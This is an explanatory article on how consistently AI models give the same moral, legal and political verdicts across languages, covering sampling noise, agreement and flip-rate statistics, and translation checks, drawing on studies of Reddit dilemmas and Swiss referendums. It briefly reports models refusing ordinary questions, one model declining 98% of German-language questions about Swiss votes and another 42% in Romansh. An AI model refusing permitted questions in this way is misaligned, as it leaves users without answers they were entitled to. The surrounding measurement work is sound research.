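# Cross-lingual consistency of AI moral and legal judgments

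## The question and the terms it needs

A multilingual AI model can give different answers to the same moral or legal question depending on the language. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) describe one such case in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. The same model judged against the parents when given the story in English and in their favour when given a standard Chinese translation.

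The model failed here on cross-lingual consistency, the degree to which a model gives the same judgment on the same item in different languages. The difference may be a malfunction, but the two verdicts alone do not establish that. A human adviser who knew both communities might also deliberately answer an English-speaking and a Chinese-speaking family differently. To say what kind of difference this is, we need some idea of how a model arrives at a verdict.

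### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. To answer it, the program picks a token, a step called sampling, then adds the token to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the sampling is. A token with raw score z is picked with probability proportional to exp(z/T), so as T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token is picked almost every time.

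The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred independent experts. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, often by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. A verdict on paternity tests can come from the training text and the feedback without anyone writing a rule about them, so it can differ between languages even if nobody intended that.

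Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. The report on AI safety illustrates it with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning first answers "sugar cube" and justifies it line by line. A model that does lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares each with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. The steps are ordinary generated text, and everything the model generates afterwards, including its verdict, depends on them.

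The input language is the language of the dilemma or legal question. The reasoning language is the one in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The two usually match, but Li and colleagues separated them by pairing English stories with Chinese reasoning and the reverse. They caution that instructing a model to reason in Chinese controls the language of its written rationale but doesn't directly reveal the underlying computation.

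Models learn that computation mostly from English text, partly because so much of the available text is in English. On 15 August 2026, English was the language of 49.5% of websites whose language could be identified, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports an English share of 43.0% in a sample from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

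The models' training text is far more English than that. Meta reported 89.7% for Llama 2. Most developers publish no such breakdown, so Takase and Honda estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages, assuming that unprompted output has the same language mix as the training text. This gave 92.3% English for Llama 3.1 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese made up most of the rest. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the reported one at 0.77 for one version and 0.80 for another, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is decent support for the estimated order of languages, but weaker support for the exact percentages.

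Takase and Honda attribute the remaining gap to incentives. Developers compete on tests that are in English or translated from English. Scores on general skills such as mathematics rise with total training effort, whatever the language, so adding Japanese or Hindi text does little to raise them. But when Takase and Honda compared models on questions about Japan, scores correlated with the computation used to train on Japanese text specifically. A model can therefore be fluent in a language and still know little about what its speakers take for granted, which is a problem when people ask it for moral advice.

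### The judgments at issue

Researchers ask these models three kinds of questions. Sacrificial dilemmas are the most stylised. In the trolley problem, the best-known example, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A utilitarian answer chooses the action that leaves the people affected best off in total, so it diverts the tram. A deontological answer follows duties and prohibitions, such as a ban on killing, even when breaking them would do more good, so it may leave the tram alone. Both labels describe answers, and a model whose answers look utilitarian may not have anything like a commitment to utilitarianism.

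The paternity-test story belongs with everyday dilemmas: quarrels over money, family and manners in which nobody dies and the details matter a great deal. Li and colleagues collected 847 of them from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. The readers had ruled against the person posting in 53.6% of cases. Li and colleagues added 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection, which they rewrote in the same first-person form. Such stories are much closer than trams to what users actually ask. They are also harder to translate, and the only yardstick for a right answer is what some group of people thought. (Reddit commenters are a self-selected group, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.)

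To describe what sways a judgment, they use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into categories. The version they adopt has six: care (sparing others harm), equality (treating people alike), proportionality (giving people what they have earned), loyalty (standing by one's group), authority (respecting rank and tradition) and purity (avoiding degradation). In the diagram for the paternity-test case, equality is the priority on the English side and loyalty on the Chinese side.

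Legal questions differ from both because they often have a correct answer, but that answer depends on the governing jurisdiction, the country or legal system whose rules apply. Users often leave the jurisdiction out. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) studied prompts of this kind, such as a question about what unemployment insurance covers. A careful system would ask which country the user means or compare several, while a less careful one gives, in fluent, confident prose, American rules to someone in Germany.

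### Where a difference between languages can come from

Parallel items are versions of one question in different languages that are intended to mean the same thing. If a model gives opposite verdicts on two parallel items, the cause may be random variation, a translation that changed the question, an answer fitted to the norms or law of the language's speakers, or error.

Random variation is the easiest to underrate. If a model rules against the parents 60% of the time and for them 40% of the time in both English and Chinese, language makes no difference to its verdicts. Yet if a researcher samples one verdict in each language, the two will disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so nearly half of such comparisons would show a "language effect" that does not exist. Two verdicts sampled in English would disagree just as often. That rate is the noise floor, which disagreement between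 languages has to exceed before it suggests a language effect. Real models vary this way to some degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs to identical inputs among the known weaknesses of current systems.

Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling but can turn a small difference between languages into opposite verdicts. If the chance of a verdict against the parents is 51% in English and 49% in Chinese, a model that always takes the likelier option will rule against them only in English. Single runs at temperature zero therefore cannot show whether the paternity-test verdicts were lopsided in each language or nearly tied.

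A translation can also change the question. Two versions have translation equivalence if they pose the same question to a competent reader of each language. Li and colleagues had language models translate their stories into natural, colloquial prose, with cultural adaptation where it seemed appropriate. In one story, YouTube became Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, and a text message became a WeChat link. Those swaps look harmless, but in another story a sister-in-law who "lives at home" in English "lies flat" there in Chinese, which is slang for having given up on effort. If a model judges her more harshly in Chinese, the reason may be that the Chinese story describes her more harshly. Li and colleagues repeated part of their work with other translation systems and concluded that translation does not drive their overall results. This supports their averages, but translation could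 still have affected the judgment of any single story.

Sometimes the answer changes because the model's output follows the norms of the people who speak the prompt's language. This is cultural adaptation, and it need not be a fault. In one of the Reddit stories, a couple take in a sister and her husband, who lost their apartment to their child's medical debts, and ask them to stop showering together. In English, the model's verdict went against the hosts for burdening exhausted guests with a pointless rule. In Chinese, it favoured the hosts, and the explanation cited what Chinese families find awkward. That may be good advice for a reader in Chengdu, but nothing in the story places the family in China, and the prompt's language was the only hint that Chinese manners were relevant.

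On legal questions, Wang and Suresh found that prompts naming no country drew answers based on Chinese rules more often in Chinese, and answers based on American rules more often in English. But a Chinese student in Boston who asks about a lease in Chinese needs Massachusetts law. One way to test whether a guess about jurisdiction caused a difference is to name the country in both prompts and see whether the answers converge.

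A model's answers can also differ between languages because it makes more errors in some of them. Takase and Honda gave a small Llama 3.1 model the same school-level math problems in several languages, and it solved 78.8% of them in English and 53.2% in Japanese. Cultural norms don't explain this gap, because the correct answers are the same in both languages.

Moral questions have no such answer key, but *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a reasonable substitute, the majority view of each language's native speakers. It scored thirteen models' verdicts on dilemmas in six languages against the speakers' judgments of the same dilemmas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the models had successfully adapted to Hindi speakers, their Hindi verdicts should have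 been close to those speakers' views, but the match was lower in Hindi than in any other language.

The argument has some weaknesses. If the Hindi speakers agreed less among themselves, no model could have scored very high against their majority. The study also tested only models that anyone can download, with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. Even so, it seems unlikely that a drop from 0.75 to 0.32 comes mostly from models adapting to Hindi speakers' norms.

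Several of these causes can affect the same item. The Chinese version of a story may be slightly harsher, the model may lean slightly towards what it has learned about Chinese families, and the case may have been close to begin with. Each of these might be too weak to reverse the verdict by itself.

### Why the difference matters

People normally ask a question in one language and see one answer. In the paternity-test case, the parents could have asked in Chinese and their son in English, and the same system would have supported each side, with no sign that it had told the other the opposite. Li and colleagues make the general point that users receive different verdicts without knowing it. They also object to the habit of testing a model's safety in English and assuming that the result holds in translation.

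The harm is more concrete in legal questions. Immigrants, international students and people who grew up with a family language tend to write in whatever language is most comfortable, as Wang and Suresh observe, and that language may have little to do with whose laws apply to them. They are also poorly placed to notice when an answer describes the wrong country's law, because they are asking about rules they don't know.

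That last difficulty is general, because most moral dilemmas have no answer key and few users can audit a legal answer. Anyone with a translation tool, however, can ask the question again in another language and compare the answers. If both versions pose the same question, under the same rules and about the same people, opposite verdicts cannot both be right, and noticing this takes no expertise in ethics or law. A model's consistency across languages is therefore one of the few signals available when nobody can check its answers directly. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, because a mistake the model picked up from mostly English text can appear in every language.

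## How agreement between languages is measured

Before each federal popular vote, the Swiss government publishes a booklet about the proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, 2026) asked nine AI models about 48 of these votes, held between March 2021 and March 2026, in all four languages. The questions are political, but tests built on moral dilemmas follow the same steps, and Barmettler published enough detail to follow them.

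### From question to verdict

Measuring agreement requires the same items in each language. Most researchers have to translate their items, and a bad translation alone can reverse a verdict. Barmettler could use the official texts in each language, although the title and date of each vote stayed in German in every version. For the main comparison, the models saw only the short summary from the voting booklet.

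Each question should go to the model as a separate request, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri did this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) with a 62-statement political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, and asked everything four times at temperature 0.5. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), Powdthavee collected 20 ratings of each moral story from each model in each of nine languages. Barmettler asked once per language, at temperature zero.

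Researchers then have to turn the replies into verdicts. Barmettler told the models to reply with only "Ja" or "Nein", or the equivalent in the other languages, and had a program search for those words. This is simple, but a model's bias towards one answer word can distort the verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent model should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run without written reasoning, often answered no to both. It scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the form of the question has no effect. Huang attributed −0.70 of that to a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 to a bias towards whichever option came last.

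A model biased toward the word "no" in English may not be equally biased toward "Nein" in German, so a test with a single yes/no question per item can make a word preference look like a difference in judgment. To avoid this, Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them. Two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

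Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. Huang recorded them separately from answers that committed to neither side. Barmettler counted unclear or rambling replies as refusals and dropped them from the comparison. Barmettler also excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused 98% of the German questions and 54% of the Romansh ones, which left eight models. Mistral was kept, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

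### Scoring agreement

For two languages, the usual score is the flip rate. If N items have a verdict in both languages,

flip rate = (number of items on which the two verdicts differ) / N.

For more than two languages, researchers often report all-language agreement, the share of items on which a model gives the same verdict in every language. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, and Barmettler both use this measure. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the Swiss votes, or 47 of 48. Mistral did so on 50.0%.

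Adding a language can only lower all-language agreement or leave it unchanged, so this measure cannot be compared directly with a flip rate from a two-language study. For yes/no verdicts, it can be roughly converted to one. When answers in four languages disagree, they split three to one or two to two, so three or four of the six language pairs differ. Qwen's four answers were not all the same on 16.7% of votes, so its average flip rate between two languages was about 8% to 11%.

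Lopsided answers also raise agreement. A model that always answered no would be perfectly consistent without taking any notice of the question. To correct for this, a researcher can calculate how often the answers would match if they were independent, given only the model's yes-rate in each language. With yes-rates a, b, c and d, that chance agreement is

C = abcd + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d),

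where the first term is the probability of four yeses and the second that of four noes. If A is the observed agreement, the chance-corrected score is

(A − C) / (1 − C).

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last two columns below show the results of these formulas for Barmettler's yes-rates and agreement figures.

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | All-language agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected score |
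|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% | 13% | 0.98 |
| Claude | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% | 13% | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% | 12% | 0.81 |
| Grok | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% | 61% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% | 14% | 0.78 |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Llama | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% | 20% | 0.48 |
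| Mistral | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% | 9% | 0.45 |

Qwen and Grok have the same raw agreement, 83.3%. But Qwen answered yes about half the time, so if its answers in different languages were independent, with the same yes-rates, they would match on 12.5% of votes. Grok answered no to nearly everything, so its answers would match on 61.1% of votes by chance. Correcting for chance gives scores of (0.833 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.81 for Qwen and (0.833 − 0.611) / 0.389 = 0.57 for Grok.

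The raw rate is the right measure for a Swiss voter who wonders whether Grok would have answered differently in French, and the corrected score for someone who wants to know whether Grok responds to the proposals in the same way in each language. But a few votes can change the corrected score a lot when a model's votes are as lopsided as Grok's. If two more votes had matched, with the yes-rates unchanged, Grok's score would have risen from 0.57 to 0.68, and Qwen's only from 0.81 to 0.86.

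The best-known score of this type is Fleiss' kappa, which takes the average agreement over pairs of raters and corrects it for chance using one pooled yes-rate. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) uses it to test models that grade other models' work, treating each language as a separate rater. On the Swiss figures, kappa would be between 0.78 and 0.83 for Qwen and between 0.45 and 0.59 for Grok, depending on how the split votes divided, so their ranking stays the same. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu's graders averaged only about 0.3.

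The top and bottom rows of the table should be read with some caution. GPT-5.4's German answers matched the real vote outcome 97.9% of the time, possibly because it had learned the results from news coverage. A model that remembers the result can give the same answer in any language without judging anything. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but the samples were small (eight votes each for Llama and Command A).

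Dropping refusals inflates Mistral's agreement score. If it answered no in German, French and Italian and refused in Romansh, the vote counts as full agreement, but three answers are more likely to match by chance than four. With Mistral's yes-rates, chance agreement is 9% over four languages and 43% over the three without Romansh. Allowing for this lowers its corrected score from 0.45 to about 0.35. Dropping refusals also affects its 82% yes-rate in Romansh, which rests on about 28 answers. Barmettler calculates that this rate would fall to about 48% if every refusal counted as a no.

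### Flips that averages hide

Comparing yes-rates, such as how often a model rules against people in each language, can hide inconsistency because verdict changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. On the Reddit stories used by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 ruled against the person posting 42.7% of the time in English and 44.8% of the time in Chinese, yet its verdict changed on 15.6% of the stories. About 9% of the stories got a harsher verdict in Chinese and about 7% got a milder one. The results for OpenAI's o4-mini were similar. It ruled against the person posting 32.2% of the time in English and 34.2% in Chinese, and its verdict changed on 17.0% of the stories.

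A difference in yes-rates sets only a minimum for the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Claude's two averages are compatible with a flip rate anywhere from 2.1% to 87.5%. Shifts can also cancel out across models. Li and colleagues found almost no overall effect of the story's language when they pooled their models, because some became harsher with Chinese stories and others milder.

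Some statistical tests also miss flips that cancel out. Barmettler compared each pair of languages with McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that flip from yes to no with the number that flip from no to yes. If the two numbers are similar, the test finds no significant difference, however large they are. Of the 48 comparisons (six language pairs for each of eight models), seven were significant, three for Llama and four for Mistral. Qwen therefore showed no detectable lean toward yes or no in any language, but its answers still differed between languages on about eight votes.

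### The noise floor

Some of those flips might have happened without any change of language. Suppose that a model answers yes to a question with probability p in German and q in French. One answer from each language will disagree if the German one is yes and the French one no, or the reverse, so

disagreement between languages = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p in German and q in French, two independent German answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two French answers with probability 2q(1 − q). The noise floor for the comparison is the average of these, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). A German answer and a French answer disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the noise floor from this leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)².

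If a model answers yes to a question with probability 0.9 in German and 0.7 in French, a German answer and a French answer will disagree at a rate of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Two German answers disagree at a rate of 0.18 and two French answers at 0.42, so the noise floor, which is the average of the two, is 0.30. Most of the 34% flip rate is therefore noise. The excess over the noise floor is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so a 20-point gap adds only four points to the flip rate, and a real language effect can look negligible.

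A model's answers to the same question can vary even within one language. To measure how much, a researcher asks each question several times in each language, then counts how often two answers differ within a language and how often they differ across languages. Suppose a model gives a particular answer with probability 0.9 in one language and 0.7 in another. With 20 answers per language, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large to detect the difference reliably from a single question, so studies have to pool many questions.

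Scores based on averages also have a noise floor. Powdthavee measured divergence as the standard deviation of the nine languages' mean ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Divergence ranged from 0.040 to 0.341 for stories that left open whether institutions were working properly. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.05, so sampling alone could produce the smallest of these spreads.

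Rewording a question can also change an answer within the same language, and translation always involves rewording, so a good control includes paraphrases. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, paraphrased each of their questions in English and compared the models' written reasoning. The reasoning was more similar between two English versions of a question than between an English version and its counterparts in other languages, so changing the language had an effect beyond rewording. That result concerns factual and scientific questions, but the same control would work for moral verdicts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues varied the wording in all three of their languages. Differences between languages remained, but the wording changed the size of particular shifts and sometimes their direction.

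### One run per language

Barmettler used a single run at temperature zero, as did Li and colleagues. Even at that setting, the same prompt can produce different answers, partly because of how graphics processors handle many requests at once (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025). Some models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), a second identical run of GPT-6 Luna reproduced 95.4% of its answers, so a flip rate of 4% or 5% between two languages would not be evidence of a language effect in that model on that task.

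The larger problem is that a single deterministic run hides p and q. It can turn near-ties into flips, and it can also conceal a real difference. For example, a model with a 90% chance of yes in German and 70% in French will answer yes in both. Repeating the run doesn't help, because the model gives the same answer each time, even on a near-tie, and the noise floor appears to be zero. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in models, warns that deterministic settings can suppress variation in a model's answers while amplifying its sensitivity to the prompt.

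Li and colleagues report a flip rate of 17.7% for Claude across their two datasets, with a confidence interval of 16.0% to 19.5%. They calculated the interval by resampling the verdicts they already had, so it estimates how much the rate might change with other stories. It doesn't measure how often Claude would have flipped if they had asked twice in English.

A little random noise can produce numbers like those in the Swiss table. If a model's answers did not depend on language, and at ordinary temperature settings it gave its usual answer to each question 95.5% of the time, four runs would all match on about 83% of questions. Qwen and Grok reached the same agreement across four languages. Nobody can tell from the published answers whether Qwen's split votes were near-ties or real differences between languages.

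Llama is a clearer case. Its yes-rate rose from 54% in French to 94% in Italian, and all three of its significant comparisons involve Italian, so language almost certainly affected its answers. But if Llama was close to undecided on many of these votes, a slight shift towards yes in Italian would have been enough to produce the whole increase. Repeated runs at a higher temperature would have shown how large the shift was.

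## Translation as a source of false disagreement

A flip is evidence about a model only if both versions of the item have the same meaning. Barmettler could rely on official texts, but researchers who translate their own items have to show that the versions are equivalent. This is difficult because a translation can be accurate by ordinary standards and still change a close verdict.

### What translation changes

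Moral questions often depend on words with no exact counterpart in other languages. "Should" lies between advice and obligation. A French translator can choose *devrait*, which is close to it, or *doit*, which is nearer to "must". A model could reasonably answer that a man should lend his brother money but doesn't have to, and a test that used *doit* would wrongly record a disagreement between its English and French answers. "Fair" causes a similar problem. German has borrowed the English word, but a translator may prefer *gerecht*, which is closer to "just", and few people would call an unfair seating plan unjust.

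Some languages also force a translator to add information. French requires a choice between the familiar *tu* and the polite *vous*, so if a scenario has a mother-in-law accusing a woman of disrespect, the French version may have to show which one the woman used. Chinese has no everyday word that means simply "cousin". The usual terms specify the cousin's sex, whether they are older or younger, and how they are related, and seniority can affect what relatives owe each other.

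Translators who aim for natural prose may add more than the grammar requires. In the story Li and colleagues used about a sister-in-law who "lies flat" at her mother-in-law's house, the Chinese translation gives the sister-in-law's age as around sixty, a detail missing from the English sentence. A reader might well have less patience with a sixty-year-old whose mother still pays her bills.

Legal terms are even harder to translate because they belong to particular legal systems. A collective bargaining agreement is a *Tarifvertrag* in Germany, a *Kollektivvertrag* in Austria and a *Gesamtarbeitsvertrag* in Switzerland, and each country has its own rules for it. In *Let's Tackle This Translation Task*, Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber tested AI models on translation from Italian into the legal German of South Tyrol, a bilingual Italian province. They used 250 sentences containing terms with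 more than one legal meaning. *Procedura concorsuale*, for example, can mean insolvency proceedings or a competitive examination for a public job. Every sentence contained enough context to settle the meaning, and the prompt listed the candidate translations, but the models used the right term in only 61% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and settings. If a translator turned an insolvency question into one about examinations, a model that answered both versions correctly would appear inconsistent.

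The answer options need translating too, and models can favour particular words. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) presented dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes in 107 languages. Models had a bias involving the word "swerving" as opposed to "keeping going", so the researchers replaced both with a plain list of the two groups at risk and posed every dilemma with the groups in both orders.

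Li and colleagues used the same English instructions and "Y" or "N" labels in every condition, so they did not have to translate the answer options. This rules out differences between answer words, but the model never received a fully Chinese request. Farid and colleagues wrote their instructions in each language and asked for verdicts as numbers. That is closer to what a real user would type, but the wording of the question can differ between languages.

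### Checking for equivalence

The traditional check is back-translation, in which someone translates the new version back into the original language and compares the two. It catches gross errors, but it can favour bad translations over good ones. One of the Reddit posters complains that a friend always made her the third person when they went out. The Chinese version says that she became an "electric light bulb", which is slang for a third wheel. A literal back-translation would make this look like a mistake. If the translator had rendered "third wheel" word for word, the back-translation would have matched the original, but the phrase would have puzzled Chinese readers.

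Farid and colleagues translated a dictionary that scores words for their moral associations into other languages and back. They measured how close each returned word was in meaning to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The averages ranged from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.81 for Hindi. Native speakers then checked the doubtful words.

Bilingual reviewers can catch problems of tone that back-translation misses. In the study by Li and colleagues, two co-authors who are native Chinese speakers fluent in English read a random sample of the translations and confirmed that the content and moral framing had survived. But a reviewer who can see the original already knows what the translation is supposed to mean. A stricter test would give each version to separate readers who know only that language, then compare their accounts of who did what and how wrong it was.

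Reviewers are hard to find for small languages. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate for their dilemmas and paid online workers to rate samples on a five-point scale. The 169 responses covered 44 of the 107 languages. Of those 44, 88.6% averaged at least 3, which on their scale means that a substantial amount of the meaning came through. That is a low standard for dilemmas in which one word can matter. Polish scored below 2.5, based on a single response. The ratings look noisy, since English scored 4.53, lower than German.

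### What similarity scores can establish

Li and colleagues could not have reviewed all 1,895 stories by hand, so they also measured similarity automatically. A program called an embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

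similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean was 0.71 for the Reddit stories translated into Chinese and 0.79 for the Chinese stories translated into English.

These averages are hard to interpret. Two-fifths of the Reddit stories scored 0.7 or lower, but some low scores belong to good translations. "Frenemy" and the Chinese expression "plastic sister" mean much the same thing but score only 0.43. A high score doesn't guarantee a good translation either, because one harsher adjective in a long story will barely change the vector. The measures that Li and colleagues report also conflict on which set of translations is better. The Chinese stories have higher embedding similarity than the Reddit stories, but translation changed the Chinese stories' length and emotional tone more.

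A more relevant check compared the moral content of the two versions. Five language models scored every story in both languages on the six moral foundations, from −2 to 2, and Li and colleagues took the median. The scores for the two versions correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones, and the average difference between languages was at most 0.021 standard deviations. This is good evidence against a systematic shift, such as the Chinese versions consistently stressing loyalty more.

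It is much weaker evidence about any single story. The models scored each version only once, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch came from translation and how much from inconsistent scoring. The scores also describe which principles the poster cares about, so a translation could make the sister-in-law sound lazier without changing any score.

Li and colleagues argue that translation bias cannot explain their results because it is about a hundred times smaller than the effects they observed, which exceed 1.6 standard deviations. But 1.6 is the gap between the models' verdicts and human verdicts, while the shift between English and Chinese is 0.64. The hundredfold comparison also mixes units, since one figure is relative to the variation among stories and the other to the variation among models.

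They also say that the Chinese stories produced larger effects despite their higher similarity score, but this depends on the measure. Averaged over their thirteen models, the flip rate was 17.9% on the Chinese stories and 20.3% on the Reddit ones. The two sets differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence either way.

### Using a different translator

If an effect depends on one translator's habits, it should shrink or disappear with another. Li and colleagues first translated the Reddit stories into Chinese with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and then again with Google Translate, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The three new versions were close to the first, with mean similarities between 0.87 and 0.90.

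They then repeated the verdicts with the Google version. With the DeepSeek translations, models that read and reasoned in Chinese ruled against the person posting 5.6 percentage points less often than in English. With Google's, the drop was 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two drops runs from about 0 to 7.4 points, so the gap could be chance, or the translator could account for half or more of the original effect. Six of the eight models in the fuller replication were still more lenient in Chinese. Reasoning language also still mattered about twice as much as input language.

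This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek's style produced the whole pattern, but the replication with a different translation system covered only the Reddit stories, not the Chinese ones. This omission matters because four of the nine models tested were more sensitive to the story's language than to the reasoning language on the Chinese stories, and Li and colleagues concede that translation or their own rewriting could be responsible.

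Changing the translator also can't remove differences in register, or level of formality, between the source texts. The Reddit stories are chatty and full of slang, while the Chinese material began as formal editorial prose. Li and colleagues name register as the main issue their checks leave unresolved. Whatever the language, a model might judge a poster more gently for writing casually than for writing formally.

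### Tests borrowed from psychology

Survey researchers and psychologists also use people's answers to detect bad translations. They test for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from two groups who are alike on the quality being measured still answer one item differently. If Germans and Italians who are equally religious by the rest of a questionnaire give different answers to the question on prayer, its translation may be the cause.

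To apply this to models, a researcher could treat each model as a respondent and fit, for each story,

log-odds of a harsh verdict = β₀ + β₁h + β₂g,

where h is how harshly the model judges the other stories in the same language, and g is 0 for English and 1 for Chinese. If β₂ is large for one story and near zero for most others, something about that story differs between the languages.

The method needs many respondents, and a study of thirteen models has few. It also cannot distinguish a bad translation from a cultural difference, so it might flag the story about the couple who showered together even if the translation were perfect. Because it compares each item with the rest, it misses any fault they all share. For example, if the Chinese word for "wrong" in the question were too strong, every verdict would shift, and so would h, but no single story would stand out.

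### Controls within one language

All these methods are meant to show that two texts are equivalent. Another approach measures how much a model's verdicts change when the text changes within a single language.

| Comparison | What could cause a flip |
|---|---|
| The same English text twice | Random variation |
| English and an English paraphrase | Random variation and wording |
| English and a round trip (English to Chinese and back) | Random variation, wording and translation errors |
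| Two independent Chinese translations | Random variation and the translators' choices |
| English and Chinese | All of these, plus the language itself |

The round trip is useful because the model reads English both times, so the prompt language cannot cause any extra flips. But each of the two translations can add errors, and the second can also undo an error from the first, turning "lies flat" back into "lives at home". The round trip therefore gives only a rough estimate of the damage in the Chinese version. Discarding every item whose verdict changes on the round trip would remove some bad translations but also many close cases, making the model look more consistent than it is.

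Paraphrases allow a more exact calculation. The noise-floor formula still applies if p and q are the shares of English and Chinese wordings that get a yes, instead of the chances of a yes on repeated runs. Disagreement between the languages still exceeds the noise floor by (p − q)², but the noise now includes variation in wording. This works even at temperature zero, where repeating a prompt gives the same answer but rewording it may not. The Chinese wordings should come from independent translators, because paraphrases of one faulty translation would all repeat its error.

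Jin and colleagues ran part of this design, testing two Llama 3 models in fourteen languages with five GPT-4 paraphrases of the opening sentence of their dilemmas. Rewording alone changed the choice in about 19% of comparisons between two paraphrases. In about a quarter of cases, fewer than four of the five paraphrases led to the same choice. One paraphrase wasn't quite equivalent, since it said the two groups were "at risk", while the original said one of them was about to die.

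A paraphrase flip rate of 19% is close to the 20.2% average that Li and colleagues found between English and Chinese for their nine fully tested models. The models and tasks differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. But if the paraphrase rate in both languages were 19%, a 20-point gap between the languages in the probability of a given answer on every item would raise the cross-language rate only to 23%. A cross-language flip rate of 20% is therefore hard to interpret without a paraphrase control on the same items.

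Jin and colleagues did not make that comparison. They measured the effect of language by how much each model's average preferences varied across the 107 languages, which is a different quantity from the flip rate. Li and colleagues ran neither a paraphrase nor a round-trip control. Levy Yeyati and colleagues came closest to the full design. They reworded a political questionnaire in three languages and found that differences between languages remained.

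### When translation hides a difference

Translation can also create false agreement. A machine translation from English into Chinese, for example, often keeps English phrasing and English assumptions about what matters in a story. A model may respond to it much as it would to the original, even if it would judge the story differently had a Chinese speaker written it.

The language effect was about twice as large when the stories were translated by DeepSeek, which was told to adapt them to Chinese culture, as when they were translated by Google Translate. The adaptations may have introduced differences that weren't in the English stories, or Google's version may have been too close to the English for the models to respond as they would to ordinary Chinese. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

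Translation can also remove differences between legal texts. Di Natale and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to translate as if there were only one variety of legal German. Suppose a researcher is testing whether a model gives Austrian answers to Austrian questions, but a translator has replaced the Austrian term *Kollektivvertrag* with the German *Tarifvertrag*. The model may then give the German rule for both countries because the question no longer contains the term that pointed to Austria.

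Researchers can avoid both errors by using items that people wrote in each language from the start. Farid and colleagues did this with 194 dilemmas per language, which they compared with translated sets. On these native items, the models matched native speakers better in English than in the other languages, so translation cannot be the main reason for that difference.

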